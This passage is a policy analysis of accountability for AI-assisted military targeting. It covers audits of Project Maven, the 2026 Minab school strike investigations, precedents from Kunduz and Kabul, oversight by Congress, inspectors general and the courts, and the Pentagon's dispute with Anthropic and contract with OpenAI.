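Classification is the usual reason such audits are not published, and the most relevant one of 2026 is entirely classified. On 10 February, the Pentagon's inspector general and the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's imagery analysis, issued a joint evaluation of how the NGA had integrated Maven. DoD OIG (2026), the Pentagon inspector general's list of recent reports, includes no redacted version.

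NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises, in unclassified form, an evaluation of how effectively the agency had integrated Maven into its own work and fielded it to the armed forces. The evaluators found that the agency had made significant progress, in accordance with Department policies, but had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. Their only recommendation was to create one, which DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists as still open.

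The audit examined how the agency adopted Maven. Its stated objective doesn't suggest that anyone sampled approved targets to see whether the approving officers had checked them, though the classified text may contain more. An agency could earn praise for getting Maven into use whether officers checked targets thoroughly or not at all.

The inspectors general have done other related work. A week later, DoD OIG issued *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, another classified document, with two recommendations. Its title points to a problem for auditors, since records from two headquarters are hard to compare if they use the same word for different things. In March, NGA OIG began a classified alert about the agency's support to "the Targeting Enterprise". On 29 June, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on open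 recommendations from five earlier evaluations, including the Maven evaluation and DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which covers how that office governs and buys AI. The memo cites a legal right to whatever people and materials the inspector general judges necessary, so on paper the inspector general has access.

The GAO publishes more, but it has mostly studied purchasing and testing. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense, and found that none of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. The Department agreed to start doing so. The GAO picked the Department's cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, because the Department, unlike most agencies, doesn't have to publish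 an inventory of its AI. It chose the cases for variety and warned that they were not a representative sample. An earlier GAO audit, reported in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier and getting repeated feedback from users.

The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's AI office had not put in place several required controls on the links between Advana, a data platform, and the 437 systems it draws from, according to MeriTalk. Advana is not a targeting system, but the same weakness in a targeting database would leave auditors unsure whether a file had changed between its source and the screen.

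In May, the Department's inspector general issued a more damaging report, a public evaluation of the Department's plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm (DoW OIG, 2026). The Intercept (2026) reported from the 43-page text that parts of the Department had stopped paying for the data platform that supported the plan and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. An auditor can use an approval log to see that a colonel approved a strike in eight seconds, but to learn that the building was a clinic, the auditor needs information about what happened on the ground, which the platform was meant to hold.

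The Department could publish more without giving an enemy any information about targets. It could release the number of approvals its auditors sampled, the share in which the officer had opened the underlying file, and the share that relied on a model version nobody had reviewed.

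## Incident reports, investigations and consequences

Weeks after the strike on the clinic, an auditor might find the colonel's eight-second approval. The analyst who worked beside him may have known the afternoon of the strike that he wasn't reading the files. The Department of Defense can learn this from her only if she reports it, which she is unlikely to do if she expects the report to end her career or his.

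Militaries hold safety inquiries to find out what went wrong so that other units can avoid it, and disciplinary or criminal investigations to establish whether someone broke a rule and deserves punishment. Investigators of both kinds need the same witnesses but have to treat them differently. A safety investigator wants people to talk freely about their own errors. But Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires an investigator who suspects a service member of an offence to explain first that the suspect need not answer and that any answer may be used as evidence. The colonel might admit to a safety officer that he stopped opening files in the third week of the war, but a sensible lawyer would advise him not to tell a prosecutor.

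### Learning from near misses

Civil aviation has the best-known system for collecting such admissions. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

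The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA's staff may telephone the person who filed a report. They then remove names and other identifying details and put the rest in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it another way. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

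Near misses are useful because they usually far outnumber accidents. Suppose 50 of the targets a headquarters considers have dangerously old files, and its analysts catch 45 of them. If the headquarters studies only mistaken strikes, it has at most five cases to learn from, and it may never hear about some of those. If the analysts also report what they caught, it has up to 50. Most of these might come from the same neglected database, which somebody could then fix. Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to write them, so random audits are better for measuring that.

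### The Senate's repository

Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would require the Department to keep a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI, and the Armed Services Committee's text also includes one. Units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, near misses, and failures in how people and machines work together. They would also have to report any case in which an AI system picked a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. The Department would analyse the reports and send its findings to the whole force, the step that failed in 1974.

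The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to model the repository on aviation safety reporting "to the extent practicable", but it omits the features that persuaded pilots to report. It does not promise confidentiality, grant immunity for honest mistakes or assign an outside body to hold the names, as NASA does. Its clause on protecting sensitive information covers military secrets, not the identity of the person reporting. Reporting would also be compulsory. That is suitable for equipment faults such as a broken sensor, but an officer whose own carelessness caused the incident would have to either disobey the reporting rule or supply evidence against himself. The Secretary could solve most of these problems in the detailed procedures, which the bill leaves to the Department.

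Even a well-designed repository would probably attract fewer candid reports than NASA gets from pilots. Pilots have a personal stake in reporting hazards because their own crew could be the next to misread a clearance, whereas an outdated file on an Iranian building doesn't endanger an analyst at headquarters.

Kelly's bill protects operators from reprisals for raising concerns about a system's reliability, controls and displays. A drone operator who complained that the stop control was too slow would clearly qualify. The analyst might qualify if she complained that the screen hid the age of each file, but probably not if she complained that the colonel never looked. The database manager may not count as an operator. The bill does not define reprisal or give its victims a remedy.

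The Military Whistleblower Protection Act fills part of the gap. It forbids reprisals against service members who tell an inspector general, a member of Congress or their own chain of command about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. An analyst with a vague worry about the pace of work might doubt that it meets this test. But a near-miss system depends on people reporting such worries early, before anyone can tell whether they amount to a violation.

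### How military aviation separates safety from blame

Confidential reporting can also protect people who deserve punishment. An officer who knowingly approved strikes on occupied homes could report them as a safety problem and hope that the matter stayed within the confidential system.

The US Air Force deals with this danger by holding two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board usually goes first and can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not use their statements to discipline them. It passes factual evidence, such as flight data, maintenance records and wreckage, to a separate accident board, but withholds the confidential statements and its own deliberations. The accident board questions the witnesses again without that promise. It writes a report for publication and preserves evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary cases. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984),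 the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements made to safety investigators.

The same division could work for targeting. After the clinic strike, legal investigators would get the log, the old file and a copy of the display, and the safety board would withhold only what the colonel had told it in confidence. He could still face charges on the other evidence. But if the log doesn't record which files he opened, the safety board may know that he approved targets without reading the files, while the prosecutor cannot prove it. Confidentiality hinders prosecution much less when records are good, because the prosecutor has less need of a confession.

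The rules would also need to require a legal investigation after any credible report of civilian deaths, whatever the safety board is doing. Otherwise, a commander could avoid one by reporting an embarrassing strike only through the confidential channel.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll at about 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official count from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the maximum toll at 168.

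The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show that it was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of pupils and was listed in a local business directory. Its brightly painted walls had been visible in satellite images since at least 2018, and recent images showed playground markings. Airwars collected these reports and photographs of missile fragments, which weapons specialists identified as parts of a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

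On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation, citing officials and others familiar with them. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's records reportedly still showed the school as part of the base.

| Claim | Basis | Standing in early December |
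|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the school on 28 February | Video, satellite images and survivors | Established |
| At least 157 people died | List of names compiled by Airwars | Well supported, though the exact total is uncertain |
| The missiles were American | Fragments, video and officials' accounts | Very likely, but not formally admitted |
| The target data were out of date | Unnamed officials describing preliminary findings | Widely reported, not officially confirmed |
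| Somebody had warned about the data | Press reports | Alleged |
| AI contributed to the error | Press report on an unpublished investigation | Alleged, and its exact role is unknown |
| The strike was a war crime | UN fact-finding mission | Disputed, with no court ruling |

Striking the wrong target by mistake is not automatically a crime. A week after the attack, Human Rights Watch (2026) rightly called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school and would be full of children before midday. The answer depends on what checks were feasible. Journalists working from public sources found the website and the playground in less than two weeks, and Central Command had presumably been planning attacks on Iranian bases for much longer.

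The UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the suspected war crime was launching indiscriminate attacks. According to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. That is consistent with a targeting mistake, because planners can aim precisely at a building and still be wrong about what is inside. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, made the more useful criticism that the mission could have said more to support its conclusion. The Pentagon holds most of the evidence a prosecutor would need about what particular people knew.

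### Maven, Claude and an old database entry

People suspected AI partly because the missiles hit Minab on the first day of the war, when Anthropic's Claude was reportedly helping to orchestrate American attacks. Maven also contributed to the early campaign. Neither fact shows that either system was used in targeting this building. Maven may have presented it to an officer, Claude may have ranked or described it, or planners may have copied it from a list people drew up years earlier. No official finding made public so far establishes which of these happened.

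*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That view does not establish what the software did at Minab. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have given it, and the reported error was in the coordinates.

The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. The chronology supports the first half of this argument. The wall went up by 2016, and the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. A government record listed a military target at Minab, so no AI had to invent one. If that entry dated from before the wall, it was already wrong when Maven began, years before anyone could ask Claude about it.

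An analyst may also have warned that data on the site was inaccurate. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of American press reporting, describes such a remark and says nobody acted on it before the strike. If this is right, "failed to update" is too gentle, because somebody decided to ignore a colleague who had found the mistake, which is more than a system fault like forgetting one entry among thousands. An investigator should be able to learn who received the remark.

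The best evidence that AI did contribute is third-hand. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the unpublished Pentagon investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. This is compatible with Baker's argument, since it is people who rely too much on software. But "overreliance" covers quite different failures. Analysts may have assumed that anything on Maven's screen was current, or commanders may have assigned too few analysts because they expected the software to catch errors. Training might correct the analysts' mistake, but only more staff or fewer targets would correct the commanders' mistake.

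Part of the failure may also have been not using AI to check the target. Software that combines satellite images with public information should be good at detecting a playground, or finding a school's website, at the coordinates of a supposed barracks. If the Department had such a tool and didn't run it on fixed targets near homes, its investigators should explain why. The complaint would then be that planners used AI to find and process targets quickly but not to look for reasons not to strike them.

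### Where the inquiries stand

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) anonymously that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school. But in March, President Trump said he thought Iran had done it. By June, according to Crust News, his response was "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." The government still had not formally accepted responsibility.

Central Command's first inquiry was short. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee on 19 May that the inquiry's only outcome was to bring the strike to his attention. He said he then ordered a fuller investigation, led by an outside organisation, which was near its end. In the same testimony he called the building "the girl's school that is an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base". That description is accurate only if the school was still part of the base despite the wall and ten years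 of separate use.

Cooper also testified that he and his staff had spent a weekend checking 39 incidents of reported harm and found that only Minab matched a US strike. The speed alone proves little, because strike records can be searched quickly, but the check relied on the command's own records of its attacks. The UN mission attributes a second strike on 28 February, which killed 22 people at Lamerd, to American missiles. Central Command denies responsibility.

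A separate intelligence review should have examined how the wrong entry survived for so long. It would have been the closest of the official inquiries to a safety inquiry. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that the military had delayed this review, although investigators in the main inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Crust News, citing the same CNN report, makes the stronger claim that nobody ever ordered the review. On either account, other target files with the same defect may have stayed in use. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, had argued in March that the law of armed conflict required learning from Minab to prevent the next failure.

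Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the investigation would stay closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*) were still assessing the strike's legality from the evidence available to outsiders. There is no sign that the Pentagon had published the investigation by early December, about 280 days after the strike.

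Some delay is reasonable, because investigators have to protect intelligence sources and a premature statement could prejudice a trial. But the Department could have admitted in March that its missiles hit the school and explained why later. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN mission also called for full compensation for the victims. The families' claim to compensation does not depend on which analyst, officer or program made the mistake.

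### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes show how much an investigation can find out when people clearly made the decisions. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building held by the Taliban. Their targeting system directed them to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on the no-strike list held there, but none of the staff noticed that the coordinates matched.

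Central Command published a redacted investigation about seven months later. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who led the command at the time, said that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of war, but that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Families received about $6,000 for each person killed.

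The second case was an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation. It killed an Afghan aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. American forces had followed his car for about eight hours and decided that he was preparing a bomb attack. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters showed that he had probably been loading water containers, and it admitted the mistake after 19 days. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief), but no violation of law. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody.

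In both cases investigators had recordings, the chain of command was fairly short, and the people who made the decision could be identified. Nobody was prosecuted, and in Kabul nobody was reprimanded. The American military rarely prosecutes honest mistakes in combat, and the military itself judges whether a mistake was honest. So if nobody faces charges over Minab, that alone will not be evidence that AI created a responsibility gap.

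The two cases also weaken the idea that more human involvement would necessarily have saved the school. Eight hours of human attention did not save Ahmadi's family, because everyone was looking for signs of a bomber. At Kunduz, a simple program that compared coordinates with the no-strike list could have raised an alarm. At Minab, as at Kunduz, somebody in the organisation seems to have had the information needed to stop the attack, but the people approving it either did not receive that information or were not persuaded by it.

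### The civilian-harm programme

The failures in Kabul and before it did lead to reform. Austin ordered a plan in January 2022, after the Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation of the Pentagon's own files on civilian deaths. The *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published that August, called for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and for specialists in the commands to advise on where civilians were and how an attack might affect them. It also called for a common data platform, more consistent inquiries into reported deaths, and people to challenge the assumptions behind a strike. This last measure directly addressed Said's finding about confirmation bias. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, and the Department issued a permanent instruction for all its parts in 2023.

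A safety system is supposed to respond to an honest mistake in roughly this way, by changing the procedure and punishing nobody. But the change lasted only as long as the Department's leaders wanted it. Hegseth has argued that restrictive rules get American troops killed, and in 2025 the Department moved to close the civilian-harm offices. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that losses of staff and of funding for the data platform had followed. The Secretary could not repeal the law that created the centre, but he was able to remove most of its staff while the law remained in force.

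In a resolution to impeach Hegseth, filed in September, Representative Thomas Massie notes that the school strike came after Hegseth had moved to repeal civilian-protection requirements, according to Crust News. The timing suggests a link between the cuts and the deaths, because the plan's specialists would have had good reason to ask about buildings next to a base, but it doesn't prove one. The wall at Minab was already several years old when the programme began, and nobody seems to have corrected the entry while the programme still had its staff. It seems fair to conclude that the cuts removed one of the few groups likely to look for such an error before a war.

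Kelly's bill would set up a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the Secretary. The office would coordinate investigations, support training, report regularly to Congress and oversee how planners take account of civilians in targeting. Creating the office by statute would stop a Secretary from abolishing it by memo. But the bill sets no minimum staff or budget, and the Secretary would choose its head, so a future Secretary could empty it as easily as Hegseth's Department emptied the last one. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum number of posts and forbidding the Department to move its money elsewhere.

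The office would also combine the two purposes that the Air Force keeps apart. It would advise planners before a strike and coordinate the investigation afterwards, so it might have to judge its own advice. Analysts might hesitate to ask for help from colleagues who could later investigate them. It would be better for the office to ensure that an investigation takes place and for someone outside the office to reach the findings.

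### Determining AI's part in a strike

An investigator at Minab should start with the history of the target. If the building was on a list before the war, the investigator needs to know who put it there, when anyone last checked it, and whether software later raised its priority. If software proposed it, the investigator needs to know what information the software used and whether it had access to anything newer than the old entry. The vendors may have some of this information, so the investigator needs access to their records as well as the Department's.

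Establishing what would have happened without AI is harder, but an exercise could help. Suppose 20 trained teams review disguised files based on real sites, including a school that an old record lists as a barracks. Ten teams use the AI system and ten use the process it replaced. If eight teams without AI catch the error and only three with AI do, the system probably makes such errors harder to notice. This would not be certain, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time even if AI made no difference, and more teams would give a clearer answer. To learn what the officers at Minab were thinking, the investigator would still need their testimony, which they are more likely to give honestly to a safety board.

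AI can also cause more deaths without making any individual decision worse. Suppose planners using the old methods could have prepared 100 targets for the first day, and one would have been wrong. With AI they prepare 1,000 at the same error rate, so ten are wrong. An investigator who studied any one of the ten would find an ordinary human error in an old file and might conclude that AI played no part. But if the school was number 600 on the list, missiles hit it that morning only because AI let planners prepare more targets in time.

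If the strike at Minab had come that evening, it would probably have hit an almost empty school. Many of the bereaved parents told reporters that the school had notified them of its closure half an hour or less before the first missile, and Airwars records that one teacher's calls got 14 of her 22 pupils collected in time. To find out whether AI brought the attack forward, an investigator needs the target list for the whole day, the order in which planners prepared the targets, and an honest estimate of how many they could have prepared without AI.

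## Oversight from outside the chain of command

The Department of Defense holds the target list for the day of the Minab strike, and its investigators can study it only as long as the Secretary lets them. Most people outside the chain of command don't owe their jobs to the Secretary, which is the main reason to involve them. But to hold an officer to account, an outsider must be able to see what happened, judge it and impose a consequence, and few can do all three.

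### Congress

On paper, Congress has the widest powers. Its committees can summon officials, hold classified briefings and subpoena documents. Using those powers against an unwilling Secretary takes a majority, and the President's party held the majority in both chambers throughout 2026. If an official defies a subpoena, a chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

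Members of Congress who learn something troubling in a classified briefing usually can't repeat it, but the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a debate or hearing. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, though few members have followed his example.

Congress therefore relies heavily on written reports, one of which has existed long enough to test. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 has required the Secretary to report by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from American operations in the previous year. For each operation that killed or injured civilians, or that officials reasonably suspect did, the report must give the date, the place and an estimated toll. A later amendment requires the Department to publish an unclassified version unless the Secretary certifies that publication would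 threaten national security.

The report on 2019 counted 132 civilian deaths but left out an attack that March near Baghuz, in Syria, where American aircraft bombed a crowd. After The New York Times revealed the attack in November 2021, Central Command acknowledged that the bombing had killed about 80 people, at least four of them civilians. The report on 2020 counted 23 deaths, while Airwars, using cautious estimates from local sources, counted 102. The Department's report also added more than 60 deaths from earlier years that it had missed. The report on 2021 appeared almost five months late. Ten of the 12 deaths it listed were those of Zemari Ahmadi and nine relatives in Kabul, whom reporters had already identified.

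The Department's figures differ from those of Airwars partly because the Department counts a death only if it judges the claim more likely true than not, and it starts by looking for a matching strike in its own records. Even so, the report has been much better at getting officials to publish what they already accept than at uncovering what they missed or hid. Its list of dates and places is its most useful feature, because outsiders can compare it with their own lists and ask about incidents the report omits.

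The yearly report on autonomous weapons is likely to do worse than the casualty report. Villagers know when a bomb has fallen, but nobody outside the Department knows which weapons have gone through senior review, so an incomplete report could go unnoticed for years. The casualty report, however, doesn't have to record whether software proposed the target or how old the intelligence was. Congress could require both details in one short amendment.

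Congress's strongest power is over money. Funding runs out unless Congress renews it, so the administration has to ask for more. This power is also more reliable than the 30-day committee objection in Coons and Reed's bill, because an appropriation is itself a law.

The authorization act for 2026 contains a small example of Congress using its control of funding to seek information. In autumn 2025 American forces were attacking boats that they said carried drugs, and members of the armed services committees wanted the unedited video. The act held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he supplied it. Members saw footage of the most disputed attack in December, while the bill was on its way to the President. Hegseth had other reasons to show it, including press reports that a second missile had killed survivors, so the budget provision doesn't fully explain the disclosure.

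The same device could work for the approval logs of a targeting program, if members of Congress knew what to ask for. They knew the boat videos existed because the administration had posted clips of them, but no one publicizes a targeting queue that way. Members are also slow to cut off money during a war. Congress did not end funding for combat in Indochina until 1973, after American troops had left Vietnam.

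### Inspectors general and the GAO

The Pentagon's inspector general can see more than most members of Congress. But the Secretary can forbid an audit or investigation that touches operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if he decides that national security requires it. Wartime targeting involves all of these. Both the inspector general and the Secretary must then explain the ban to Congress, which probably discourages Secretaries from imposing one.

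Informal pressure is harder to trace. According to the Times, the inspector general's office looked into the Baghuz strike after an Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime, but its report came out late and did not mention the strike. Gene Tate, an evaluator in the office, said he lost his job because he complained about this.

The inspector general's job isn't secure either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate anyone, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again.

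An inspector general can publish a finding and recommend a remedy, but can't impose one. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that Hegseth had broken Department rules by using his personal phone to send details of an imminent attack on Yemen. Hegseth, who had declined to be interviewed, called the report a total exoneration and stayed in office.

The GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress. The President cannot dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. The GAO can sue for records that an agency withholds, but not for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. That exception could cover much of the material used to select a target.

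The GAO can't compel change either, yet by its own count agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. But most of those recommendations ask for something like a clearer plan or a better definition. The Department readily agreed to collect lessons from its AI purchases, but it would be much less willing to halve the number of targets a headquarters approves in a day.

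### Why the courts rarely hear these cases

Unlike an auditor, a judge can order testimony and payment. Suppose the families of people killed in the clinic sue in an American court.

| Barrier | The rule | Effect on the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | A plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy | The families qualify, but an American group that merely objects to the software does not |
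| Limits on suing the government | The law that allows negligence claims excludes wartime combatant activities and injuries suffered abroad | An ordinary negligence claim against the United States fails twice over |
| Political questions | Judges leave some decisions to the President and Congress | A judge would probably decline to decide whether the attack was justified |
| State secrets | The government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security | The families may never see the log, the ranking or the old file |
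| Contractor defences | The *Boyle* defence, and the bar on claims arising from combat | The vendor probably escapes |

The state-secrets privilege depends heavily on courts trusting the government's claims of secrecy. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of men killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The justices accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained it in 2000 and found that it described poor maintenance and contained very little that looked secret.

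*Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017) shows how the political-question barrier works. On 29 August 2012 an American drone killed five men in Khashamir, a village in Yemen. They included Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had recently preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. According to the family, three strangers had asked to meet Salem, and Waleed went along to protect him. The family believed this was a "signature strike", an attack on people whose behaviour fits a pattern and whose names the operators may not know. If so, it resembles a strike on targets that a program has ranked.

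The family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, not for money. They relied on US laws against extrajudicial killing and breaches of international law. The government answered that no court could hear the case, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed. To judge the strike, the court would have had to decide whether officials had good enough reason to attack and whether the danger to bystanders was acceptable. In a 2010 case about a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by American missiles, it had already held that such decisions belong to the executive. The case therefore ended before anyone had to produce evidence about how the operators chose the men.

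Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that decision and then a separate opinion regretting it. She asked who would check the executive if judges would not, and called congressional oversight "a joke".

A statute on human control might lower this barrier a little. In the Sudanese case Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued that courts should not treat a dispute as a political question when Congress has passed a law about it, because doing so would let the executive ignore the law. On that view a judge could decide whether an officer had the information that section 1647 of the Senate bill requires. But the families would still need a law that lets them sue, and Congress has reasons not to pass one. Officers would have to defend wartime decisions in court years later, and an enemy's supporters might sue just to find out how targeting works.

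In 2026, American judges closely examined the Pentagon's dealings over military AI, but at the request of a company, Anthropic. It had standing because it could show that it was losing business, and procurement law gave it a way to sue.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

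Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

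Lin found it undisputed that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used Claude. The company would have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, the press or the Department itself.

Asking questions carried a risk too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, lists the reasons Under Secretary Emil Michael gave for distrusting Anthropic. One was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but either way, other suppliers now know that such a question can count against them.

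The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

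On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier's motives don't matter if it might manipulate a product to deny the customer some of its functions. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department will need new versions. The majority also disagreed with Lin, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

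The appeals court's ruling has the larger practical effect. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There is no sign that the court had decided by early December, and the designation stands in the meantime.

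### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had protected against the same uses in other ways. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against intentionally surveilling Americans. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and that some of its staff with security clearances would stay involved.

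The clause on weapons is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop. If Department policy doesn't require a person to control a particular weapon, the clause may not forbid anything. OpenAI argued that citing the 2023 version protects the limit from later changes to the directive, but the 2023 version is already permissive.

The technical arrangements look more useful. A model in a distant data centre can't easily steer a drone that has lost its radio link, and staff who work with the customer might notice a misuse that Anthropic couldn't see. But a headquarters could still use OpenAI's model to rank buildings for an officer who approves each one in eight seconds, which Anthropic's terms, on their face, didn't forbid either.

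### Whether a vendor should set limits

A supplier often knows best where its product fails. In January Amodei wrote to the Department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing the Department on operations. An engine maker that sets a maximum temperature is not making defence policy, and a company that thinks its model can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians is in a similar position. The Department can still choose another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

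The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic objected on principle as well as on grounds of reliability. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. If companies decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, the rules will differ between suppliers and may change with a new chief executive. Commanders also need to know that software they have planned around will still do the job next month. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department.

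Hegseth's side is right that elected governments should set the general rule, but that doesn't mean a company must sell its product for every use the law allows. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, accepted that the Department could choose any vendor it liked. It is harder to decide what else the Department may do to a company that refuses, and the two courts have reached different answers.

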